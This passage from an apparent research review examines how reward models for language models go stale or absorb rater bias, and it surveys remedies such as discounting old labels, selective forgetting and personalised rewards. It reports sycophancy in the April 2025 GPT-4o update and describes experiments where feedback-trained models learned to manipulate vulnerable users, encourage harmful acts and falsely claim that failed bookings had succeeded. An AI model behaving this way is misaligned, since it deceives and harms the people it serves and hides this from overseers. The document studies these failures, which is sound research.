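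Training on old conversations can also give a policy habits that the reward model doesn't reward. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so the reward model couldn't favour them. The policy's emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the policy copying the style of earlier turns, so refitting the reward model wouldn't have solved the problem.

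In other cases the problem came from the reward model. Users who wrote in Hindi often got replies in English, and the team found that the reward model favoured English responses to Hindi prompts. They collected extra comparisons to correct this and added examples of the failure to the policy's training data. On a set of difficult cases, the rate of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

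### When the reward model approved and users did not

Before each release, the team calculated how often the reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old version's. Successful releases usually had win rates between 50% and 65% on this measure. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on user traffic but 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and specialists. In a week-long test on live users, engagement breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

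Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overoptimisation, which led the policy to produce responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. However, they describe the two win rates inconsistently. The main text presents them as results on two sources of conversations, while a figure caption attributes them to reward models trained on those sources. Either way, the disagreement between the win rates was a warning that the high score might not reflect a better model.

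Emoji use also rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it afterwards. Emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 improved engagement depth by 18.2%.

The team then set a limit of 65% on the reward model's win rate, and ideally wanted it near 60%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, and engagement improved again. One failure and three successes are little evidence for the exact number, but the limit does guard against the most obvious form of the problem. It protects less well against a reward model that is out of date. If the reward model can no longer tell good responses from bad ones, its win rate will be close to 50%, well within the limit, even if the new version is worse.

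The average reward score wouldn't reveal the problem either, because scores for different prompts aren't comparable. In Meta's data, longer conversations got systematically lower scores. When the team picked the prompts with the lowest average scores to find difficult ones, role-play and romantic conversations were over-represented fourfold. Developers therefore need fresh comparisons to check whether a reward model still works.

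### How reliable are the fresh labels?

Fresh labels are also noisy, which can hide changes in the reward model's accuracy. To measure this effect, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set taken from user traffic. They trained reward models on different selections of these labels, then tested them against one randomly chosen label per pair and, separately, on only the pairs where all three annotators agreed.

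| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on agreed labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Agreed pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All three labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Training on the new labels improved accuracy by about 4 points on pairs where annotators agreed, but by at most 1.2 points on single labels. A developer who tested only on single labels might conclude that the new data had not improved the reward model.

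If the reward models did no better than chance on pairs that divided the annotators, only about half of the pairs can have had unanimous labels. The other half add noise to the single-label test, which may explain why the gains there were smaller. A second type of reward model, which reads both responses together before choosing, had similar gains of 5 to 6 points on agreed pairs and 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels.

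Disagreement between people did much less harm in training than in testing. The reward model trained on one random label per pair performed as well as the one trained only on pairs that people agreed on. Nie and colleagues caution that this result may not hold where factual accuracy matters. Testing only on agreed pairs also leaves out the cases where people want different things, so a reward model could pass the test and still serve a minority badly.

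On unseen single labels, these reward models scored about 60%. That is close to the 56–62% that Meta's reward models scored on unfamiliar static batches, but well below the 72–75% that Meta's models scored on batches included in their training data. The labels in the two tests may differ in quality, but the gap makes it more important to know whether Meta's batch tests used held-out pairs.

### Testing new prompts and new responses separately

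In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) changed the prompts and the responses separately. They also asked whether a separately trained (explicit) reward model handles such changes better than the implicit one that DPO produces. Both can represent the same reward functions, but they may not generalise equally well from limited data.

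To test accuracy on new prompts, the researchers trained on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and tested on comparisons of summaries of news articles. The same labellers judged both, so a change of annotators couldn't explain the results. To test accuracy on new responses, they trained on UltraFeedback, kept its prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests.

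In a broader test, Lin and colleagues trained reward models on one of three datasets and tested them on five others. On held-out data from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward model were equally good, and the explicit one won 52% of the comparisons. Both were less accurate on the other datasets, but the explicit one won more than 90% of the time. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most. Each dataset has its own prompts, responses, annotators and instructions, so these tests change several things at once.

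The difference also affected the policy. In iterative DPO, the policy writes new responses, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains the policy on those labels. Two rounds raised a model's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture that learning to write preferred responses is harder than learning to recognise them. They tested older models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and don't claim that the results hold for larger ones. Even so, their results show that equal accuracy on held-out data is a poor reason to choose the implicit reward, because the difference appeared only when the data changed.

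### Giving old labels less weight

New labels fill gaps in what the reward model has seen, but they don't cancel old labels that have become wrong. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, therefore give older labels less weight. Their method, non-stationary DPO, allows the reward for a response to change over time and changes the DPO loss to:

loss = − sum over labels of γ^(T − t − 1) · ln σ(margin)

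Here T is the current time step, t is the step when the annotator made the choice, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels have a weight of 1, and each earlier step multiplies the weight by γ. With γ = 0.95, a label from 50 steps ago has a weight of about 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

In the wine-stain case, people wanted the short answer for the first 70 of 100 steps and the long one for the last 30, so ordinary DPO strongly favours the outdated short answer. With γ = 0.95, the last 30 steps have 79% of the total weight, and the policy favours the long answer by about 570,000 to 1 at β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities. If the change had come only five steps ago, the new labels would have 23% of the weight, and the policy would still favour the short answer. The right γ therefore depends on how recently preferences changed.

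The researchers tested the method on several kinds of simulated drift, starting with a small artificial problem in which the true preferences gradually turned from one direction to another. Discounting and a sliding window that drops old data both clearly beat ordinary DPO. Final accuracy was about the same for any γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

One experiment used survey questions on global issues and gradually replaced American answers with those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 time steps. Llama 2 7B trained with discounting predicted the final preferences on new questions more than 60% of the time, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the trend barely helped.

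In the change-point experiments, one reward model labelled UltraFeedback responses before the change and another labelled them afterwards. The researchers put the change at step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and varied how often the two reward models disagreed. When they disagreed on up to 70% of pairs, discounting and ordinary DPO did about equally well. When they disagreed on nearly all pairs and the change came late, most of the training labels were wrong by the end, so ordinary DPO learned the old preferences and was up to 20 points less accurate than discounting.

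A similar experiment switched from labels based on helpfulness to labels based on safety, and discounting again did better. The researchers set γ using the known date of the change, which a developer usually couldn't do.

### What discounting costs when nothing has changed

If preferences are stable, old labels are as informative as new ones, so discounting them wastes information. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 per step and the same number of labels at each of 100 steps, the weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of 39% of the data.

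This waste may be too small to notice when data is plentiful. Son and colleagues found that discounting matched ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback when there was no drift. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker, though. For a simplified type of policy, they prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of labels, compared with n^(−1/2) for methods that assume fixed preferences. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many labels with discounting, compared with 4 times as many for those methods. These bounds are upper limits, so they don't show that discounting needs that much more data.

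Discounting can also remove useful variety. If a rare type of prompt appears only in old data, a fixed γ reduces its weight even if everyone still agrees about the answer. Meta's results seem to support the opposite approach, since its reward models needed to cover more kinds of conversation and old labels apparently did no harm.

### Forgetting only what has changed

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) aims to avoid this waste by forgetting selectively. A person who starts to prefer short answers probably still wants accurate ones, so the system has no reason to discard what it knows about their preference for accuracy.

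PEARL is a small neural network that picks one of several responses for a particular user and then sees only that user's rating of the chosen one. It doesn't train the language models that write the responses. The network records how much evidence it has about different features of a response, and normally its confidence only grows. When a rating differs from the prediction by more than that user's recent average error, PEARL lowers its confidence about the features of that response and leaves the rest alone. It then picks the response with the highest value of:

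predicted rating + 4 · (user's recent error) · (uncertainty about the response)

PEARL picks the response with the highest predicted rating when it predicts a user's ratings well. For other users, it tries responses it has less information about.

The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, where each person rated responses from several language models. They trained the network on some of the ratings, then simulated drift by inverting some users' ratings, so that those users' favourite responses became their least favourite. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The "greedy" method keeps learning but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

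| Users with inverted ratings | No further learning | Greedy | PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When the preferences of 75% of users were inverted, the model that had stopped learning did worse than random choice. Most of the recovery came from continuing to learn, and PEARL added another 2 to 5 points. With no drift, PEARL scored 0.681 and the greedy method 0.684, so preparing for change lowered the score only slightly.

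Forgetting everything at the same rate did much worse in the PRISM test than in the experiments by Son and colleagues. When half the users' preferences were inverted, the best sliding-window method scored 0.560, below the greedy method, which had no mechanism for forgetting. The difference probably comes from the kind of drift. Son and colleagues changed the preferences behind all new labels, so recent data was the best guide for every prompt. In the PRISM test, half the users hadn't changed, so a sliding window discarded useful information about them.

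Inverting a user's ratings is a poor simulation of the change PEARL is meant to handle, because it reverses all of that user's preferences at once, including any preference for accuracy. The drift is partial only because other users' preferences stay the same. The test therefore supports adapting to each user separately more than it supports forgetting one preference while keeping another.

### Tracking one person's changing preferences

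A language model that reads a user's earlier conversations might adapt to that person without retraining. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current models can track a user in context this way, so its scores don't show how well a fitted reward model holds up.

Real conversations rarely show when a preference changed, so the researchers generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a restaurant owner at first finds stories comforting, but after several major life events she prefers step-by-step plans. The model reads the whole history and picks one of five responses. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong responses matches the user's old preference.

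The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which makes low scores more likely. Of two newer models tested on a sample of 200 questions, Gemini 4 Argon scored 63.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5%.

Changed preferences account for only part of the difficulty. The 25 models averaged 25.1% on preferences that had changed and 27.9% on those that hadn't. But when they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, more than the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. In a further test on the sample, the two newer models received only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the new preference raised accuracy from 27% to 49% for GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 69% for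 Gemini 4 Argon. Models therefore have particular trouble working out a new preference that the user hasn't stated.

### How often do real preferences change?

Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks about everyday preferences, such as food, daily routines and attitudes to risk. Participants described an event they expected in the next two weeks, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again in the next survey. For 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

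Some of this movement is probably noise. If each rating varied at random with a standard deviation of a little over one point, about the same share of events would meet this threshold even if no preference had changed. Comparing events that happened with events that participants cancelled would help separate noise from real changes in preference, but the published estimate excludes cancelled events. Because 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, they are a poor sample of the public, though perhaps a better one of the people who label preference data.

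The survey measured what people like in daily life, and someone can change their diet or routine without changing their view of which chatbot response is better. The experiments on non-stationary DPO and PEARL simulated their drift, and Meta's batches contained different pairs of responses each time. None of these studies had annotators judge the same pairs again months later, so they don't show how quickly real preference labels go out of date.

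## Does training on user feedback keep the model aligned?

Developers can keep a reward model up to date with feedback from users, who judge the latest model's answers to their own questions and do so for free when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on this feedback is commercially attractive to companies and could produce a model that adapts to each person.

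Even recent user feedback has two weaknesses. People reward answers that please them at the moment, which may not be good for them. The model's answers can also change what people want, so later feedback may reflect preferences the model helped create.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear even when this was false or unwise. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, followed on 2 May by the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

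According to the second post, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 above the candid one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer leads by 0.14. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy is then about 4 times as likely to give the candid answer as the flattering one. If only the weights change, to 50% each, the flattering answer leads by 0.10 and becomes about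 2.7 times as likely as the candid one.

Before release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small number of people. But these tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users preferred agreeable answers, that would have raised the test results as well as the training reward. Checking a reward model on held-out labels that share its bias has the same problem.

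OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Before this release, some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. It decided to launch because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

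The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into. In its first post, it said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

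### What outsiders could check

Anyone using ChatGPT that weekend could see the behaviour. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

The cause was much harder to check. MacStories pointed readers to examples collected by the developer Simon Willison and the academic Ethan Mollick, and to a change in the system prompt that might have been responsible. OpenAI blamed the training instead. Its emergency change to the system prompt reduced much of the harm, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because new instructions can suppress behavior that came from training.

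OpenAI's two explanations also differ in emphasis. In the first, the company says it focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it blames a combination of changes and calls this an "early assessment". Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. Neither post gives the weights of the reward signals or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs data. The episode is therefore strong evidence that a sycophantic model can pass a company's tests and please its users in trials, but weaker evidence that the thumbs data made it sycophantic.

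### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed existing human preference data and found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's beliefs. This held even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Checks based on agreement can miss sycophancy, as they can miss other biases that annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about biases that come from shared working conditions. Sycophancy also resembles instance-dependent noise, since the errors occur mainly when the user has revealed an opinion.

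A study published in *Science* in March 2026 measured how often chatbots side with users and how people respond. Its preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of 11 models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-7B, three Llama models and two Mistral models. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew.

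On general advice questions, human answers that took a clear position endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 47% higher on average. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

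Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that, across these two sets, the models endorsed users 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because it is the average of 47 and 51, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design. The same design means the Reddit test can't show whether the models were too lenient in general or would have sided just as often with posters the community supported.

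Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read an AI response that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified. The table shows how average ratings differed between the supportive and critical versions.

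| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's responses | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

In the published version of the study, more than 2,400 participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, which suggests that they didn't notice the flattery. The co-author Cinoo Lee told O'Brien (2026), in *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’*, that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference.

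These experiments show that people prefer support to criticism, but not that they prefer support to accuracy. In the second experiment, the disputes were deliberately ambiguous and the critical AI was instructed to condemn the user, so some participants may have rated it poorly because it was unfair. Without a balanced AI for comparison, it's also unclear how much of the difference in self-righteousness came from flattery and how much from criticism.

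The preference is also mild. Judging by the preprint's margin of error, the gap in quality ratings in the second experiment is about a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen person's rating of the supportive AI would be higher than another person's rating of the critical AI about 59% of the time.

### How training strengthens a mild bias

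At β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, a 59–41 split in the labels would make the policy favour the supportive answer by 38 to 1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this kind of amplification happens. They consider prompts in which the user reveals a false belief and sort the responses into those that agree with it and those that don't. If p is the share of agreeing responses from the starting model, training changes that share by:

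p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, m₀ is its average over the others, and Z is its average over all responses. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If optimisation is weak, comparing the two groups' average rewards is enough.

The result also depends on how often the starting model agrees with users. With the 59–41 split, a model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 97% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time would rise to 28%, and one that agreed once in ten thousand responses would stay below 1%. A model that is already very confident of the facts is therefore much harder to make sycophantic.

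Shapira and colleagues trace the reward gap between agreeing and correcting responses to the labels. For every pairing of an agreeing response with a correcting one, they calculate the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one, then average these log-odds over all pairings. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, the agreeing responses have a higher average reward exactly when this average is positive.

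Agreeing responses can win most comparisons even when the reward favours correction on average. For example, if they win 60% of the time against nine ordinary corrections but only 1% of the time against a tenth, unusually good one, they win 54% of comparisons overall. Their average log-odds of winning are still slightly negative, because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine mild preferences for agreement.

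To measure how common the problem is, the study added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, it generated 64 responses that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger sample made agreement with the error more frequent on these prompts and less frequent on the others.

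On most prompts, the reward models scored truthful answers higher, and optimisation helped. The experiment doesn't prove that annotators' bias caused the failures, since a reward model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones could fail in the same way.

In theory, developers can correct this bias by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. In the 59–41 example, a penalty of 0.36 would cancel the bias. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty stops agreement from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. But developers need to detect reliably both that a response agrees with the user and that the user is wrong, and a policy can learn to exploit detection errors.

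They also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt labels the responses, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should be more biased than labels from independent annotators, because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

### Training against simulated users

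Williams and colleagues tested what happens if a developer keeps training a model on user feedback. They started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they retrained Llama with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of pairs of responses.

The researchers tested four situations in which they expected trouble. When simulated users wanted support for violence, theft or drug use, the model learned to encourage them. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even extreme views. When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead gave higher ratings later. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded,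 which users couldn't check. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training, and similar ones appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

All the users in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore made only some users in the therapy-style conversations easy to mislead, and hinted at this in the model's background information. Even when just 2% of users were easy to mislead, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the hints didn't describe the users as gullible.

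So few users are enough because the formula for the best policy gives a separate solution for each prompt, regardless of how common the prompt is. The model could tell these users apart from everyone else, so it gave them exactly what they rewarded. Training on feedback from paid annotators carries somewhat less of this risk, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge its response.

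Harmful behaviour towards a small share of users is hard to see in averages. If a model gives harmful answers only to 2% of users, its overall rate of harmful answers rises by at most two percentage points, and those users give it higher ratings. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained on feedback from a group in which 2% of users could be misled scored about the same as before training.

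The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style conversations, but it improved scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, though, the trained model switched from lying about bookings to discouraging users from booking at all, which was harder for the filter to detect.

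The study used simulated users, so it shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation but doesn't measure how often that would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which RLHF led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding answers.

The GPT-4o update came about five months after their paper and involved real users' ratings, but people reported general flattery, with no sign that the model singled out a few vulnerable users. The study by Cheng and colleagues also suggests that the bias extends well beyond a small minority, because the preference for the supportive AI held across the personal traits measured, including personality and attitudes to AI.

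### Whose preferences count if the model can change them?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the AI after it had influenced their view of the dispute. Someone who became more convinced they were right may have rated it highly partly for that reason. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) asks which preferences a system should serve when it can change them.

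In their example, an AI can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob doesn't want to see them and values each exposure at −100. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further exposure at +100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and the AI acts three times.

| What the AI does | Judged by Bob's initial preferences | Judged by his current preferences at each step | Judged by his final preferences |
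|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows conspiracy theories three times | −300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +300 |

Judging the AI by the user's final preferences gives it the strongest incentive to change the user. Even a single exposure scores +100 by that standard, because the user's earlier objection to it no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary RLHF is closest to this case, since annotators rate a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Users also give a thumbs-up after reading the response.

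Scoring each step by the user's preferences at the time counts his first objection, but his later approval can outweigh it. The total score is zero after two exposures and positive after three. A system that plans further ahead therefore has a stronger incentive to change his preferences.

A shorter planning horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait pleases people at first and disappoints them later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will show it, while one that plans further ahead may not. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help in such cases, but it wouldn't protect Bob, who ends up satisfied.

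Serving Bob's initial preferences would protect him here. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the AI would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would try to win him back if he lost interest. Serving initial preferences can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served only his initial ambition would keep pushing him to write.

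Updating the reward model doesn't solve the problem. If the model being trained changed people's preferences, giving newer labels more weight, as Son and colleagues do, would help the new preferences replace the old ones sooner, because a label's date doesn't show why someone changed their mind.

### When people want to be changed

Some influence on users' preferences is welcome. People use tutors and therapists because they hope to think or feel differently afterwards, and an AI that never changed anyone's preferences would be useless for either purpose. Carroll and colleagues accept this and point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence looks desirable. If Bob dreaded exercise and came to love it after one session, the table would be identical, but most people would probably approve.

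We therefore can't tell good influence from bad by the numbers alone. One cautious rule that Carroll and colleagues propose allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. It allows the AI to teach a student who asks for lessons and is later glad of them. For Bob and the reluctant exerciser, it allows the AI only to do nothing. The rule prevents manipulation, but it also prevents some changes that people would later be grateful for.

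Carroll and colleagues compare eight such standards and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. In their opening example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order her some. Neither obeying nor refusing the later request is clearly right. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whether to follow someone's earlier or later wishes.

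## Do the alternatives to a single reward model remove the problem?

Proposed replacements for the single score include predicting a range of scores, fitting a separate reward for each user, choosing responses by a voting rule, and replacing fitted preferences with written rules and automatic checks. To remove the problem, a method would have to tolerate wrong labels, represent people who disagree, and detect when preferences change. None of these methods does all three, although most improve on the single score in at least one respect.

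### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how much people's scores for a response would vary. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts the average and variance of a single bell curve, which can show that people disagree but not that half of them love a response and half hate it.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit with a small diffusion model that refines random noise step by step into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can cluster around several values. An ensemble's scores vary because its fitted models differ, whereas a distributional model is trained to capture how the ratings themselves vary.

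The researchers compared the predictions with a version of HelpSteer2 that keeps dissenting ratings. On the five-point helpfulness scale, the predicted scores were on average 0.80 points from the actual ratings, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same spread for every response. For correctness, the baseline did slightly better on two of the three measures. The model predicted several clusters for 63% of responses that got both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of responses where people nearly agreed.

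The predicted spread of scores helps most when a system can decline to judge. On one benchmark, setting aside the 30% of comparisons with the most uncertain scores raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1%. If the system has to choose every time, it can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the average score. Wang and colleagues used a multiple of 0.4, which improved accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

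Such a penalty also changes whose preferences prevail. Suppose half of the users rate one response 4 and the other half rate it 0, while everyone rates a blander response 1.5. The divisive response has the higher average, 2, but its standard deviation is also 2, so the penalty lowers its score to 1.2, below the bland response. By default, Wang and colleagues average the 32 samples into one score, so the disagreement is lost again before it can affect the policy.

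A distributional reward model learns the spread of ratings, but a wide spread doesn't show why people disagree. Ratings of the same response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases for helpfulness and 42% for correctness. Taste is a less convincing explanation for disagreement about correctness, so some of this disagreement is probably error. The model learns the errors along with the differences of taste. It also can't detect preference drift, because the spread it learns comes from its training data.

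### A separate reward for each person

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular user will prefer. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give each user a short list of weights and use the same features of the response for everyone:

reward for user i = (shared features of the response) · (weights of user i)

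The model learns the features from all users' labels, so each person's choices only have to determine a few weights. This works if the features capture everything that matters to people and if users differ enough to reveal every feature. When there is too little data for individual weights, Park and colleagues fit one reward per cluster of similar users, much as MaxMin-RLHF does. Clustering gives each reward more labels but ignores differences within a cluster.

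Other methods avoid retraining for each new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains one model to infer a new user's reward from a few examples of that user's choices. The method still assumes that each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and that their reward is linear in known features.

In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), Mao, Shi and colleagues score every response separately for helpfulness and verbosity and let each user weight the two. A user who wants the full page about the wine stain would put more weight on verbosity. If few people in the training data wanted that combination, the method generates responses for several nearby combinations and picks the one that best fits the user's own weights. For unusual preferences, the method beat repeated sampling with the user's exact weights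 in up to 69% of comparisons. But both scores come from one fixed reward model, and Mao and colleagues assume it is accurate for every combination of weights, including rare ones.

### How much each user must supply

A pooled model can learn from every annotator, but a personalised one depends on each user's limited feedback, as *PerSPL* (2026) points out. *P-GenRM* (2026) measures how much feedback is enough for one such model.

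| Preference pairs per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% |
| 2 | 64.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% |
| 4 | 72.5% |

Three comparisons are easy for a user to provide, but they leave a lot of room for error. Suppose a user prefers short answers but picks the wrong one by mistake 20% of the time. If the user compares a short and a long answer three times, there is a 10% chance that most of the labels favour the long one. A pooled model averages such mistakes over thousands of labels. *PerSPL* tries to make up for the lack of labels by having the model predict each user's preferences for unlabelled responses and then train on its own predictions. This makes more use of the few labels available, but it can also spread the mistakes in them.

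Personal labels also go out of date. A personalised system can adapt quickly if it keeps collecting feedback, as PEARL did, but three choices recorded when someone opened an account would not show how their preferences changed later. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that researchers working on representing diverse views mostly question how to combine people's preferences, and take for granted that each person has a preference and that the labelling task measures it. If a user's ratings of the same reply swing widely, a personal reward model has nothing stable to learn.

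### Telling users what they like to hear

Personalisation can also make sycophancy worse. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which proposes a personalised reward model, warns that such systems will learn to say what each user most wants to hear. It recommends using them alongside a separate check against strict ethical guidelines.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured a related effect at Meta. They wrote 3,298 messages from fictional users, each making a claim that an assistant shouldn't simply accept, and gave them to 14 language models. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.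 A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the message.

The effect shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A long conversation about maths and science, with no profile, slightly reduced inappropriate agreement. The experiment put the profile in the prompt and didn't train the models on a personalised reward, so it doesn't measure the effect of such training. It does show that many models already agree too readily when given a user's profile, and a reward based on what that user likes could strengthen this tendency.

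Personalisation may also narrow what people see, so someone who always prefers the same kind of answer might never learn that others exist. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by checking how many of the standard answers to a question a model's personalised responses still include. Retrieving more or fewer stored memories about the user hardly affected the results, which suggests that the profile itself causes the problem and that trimming the memory wouldn't solve it.

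### Choosing responses through a game

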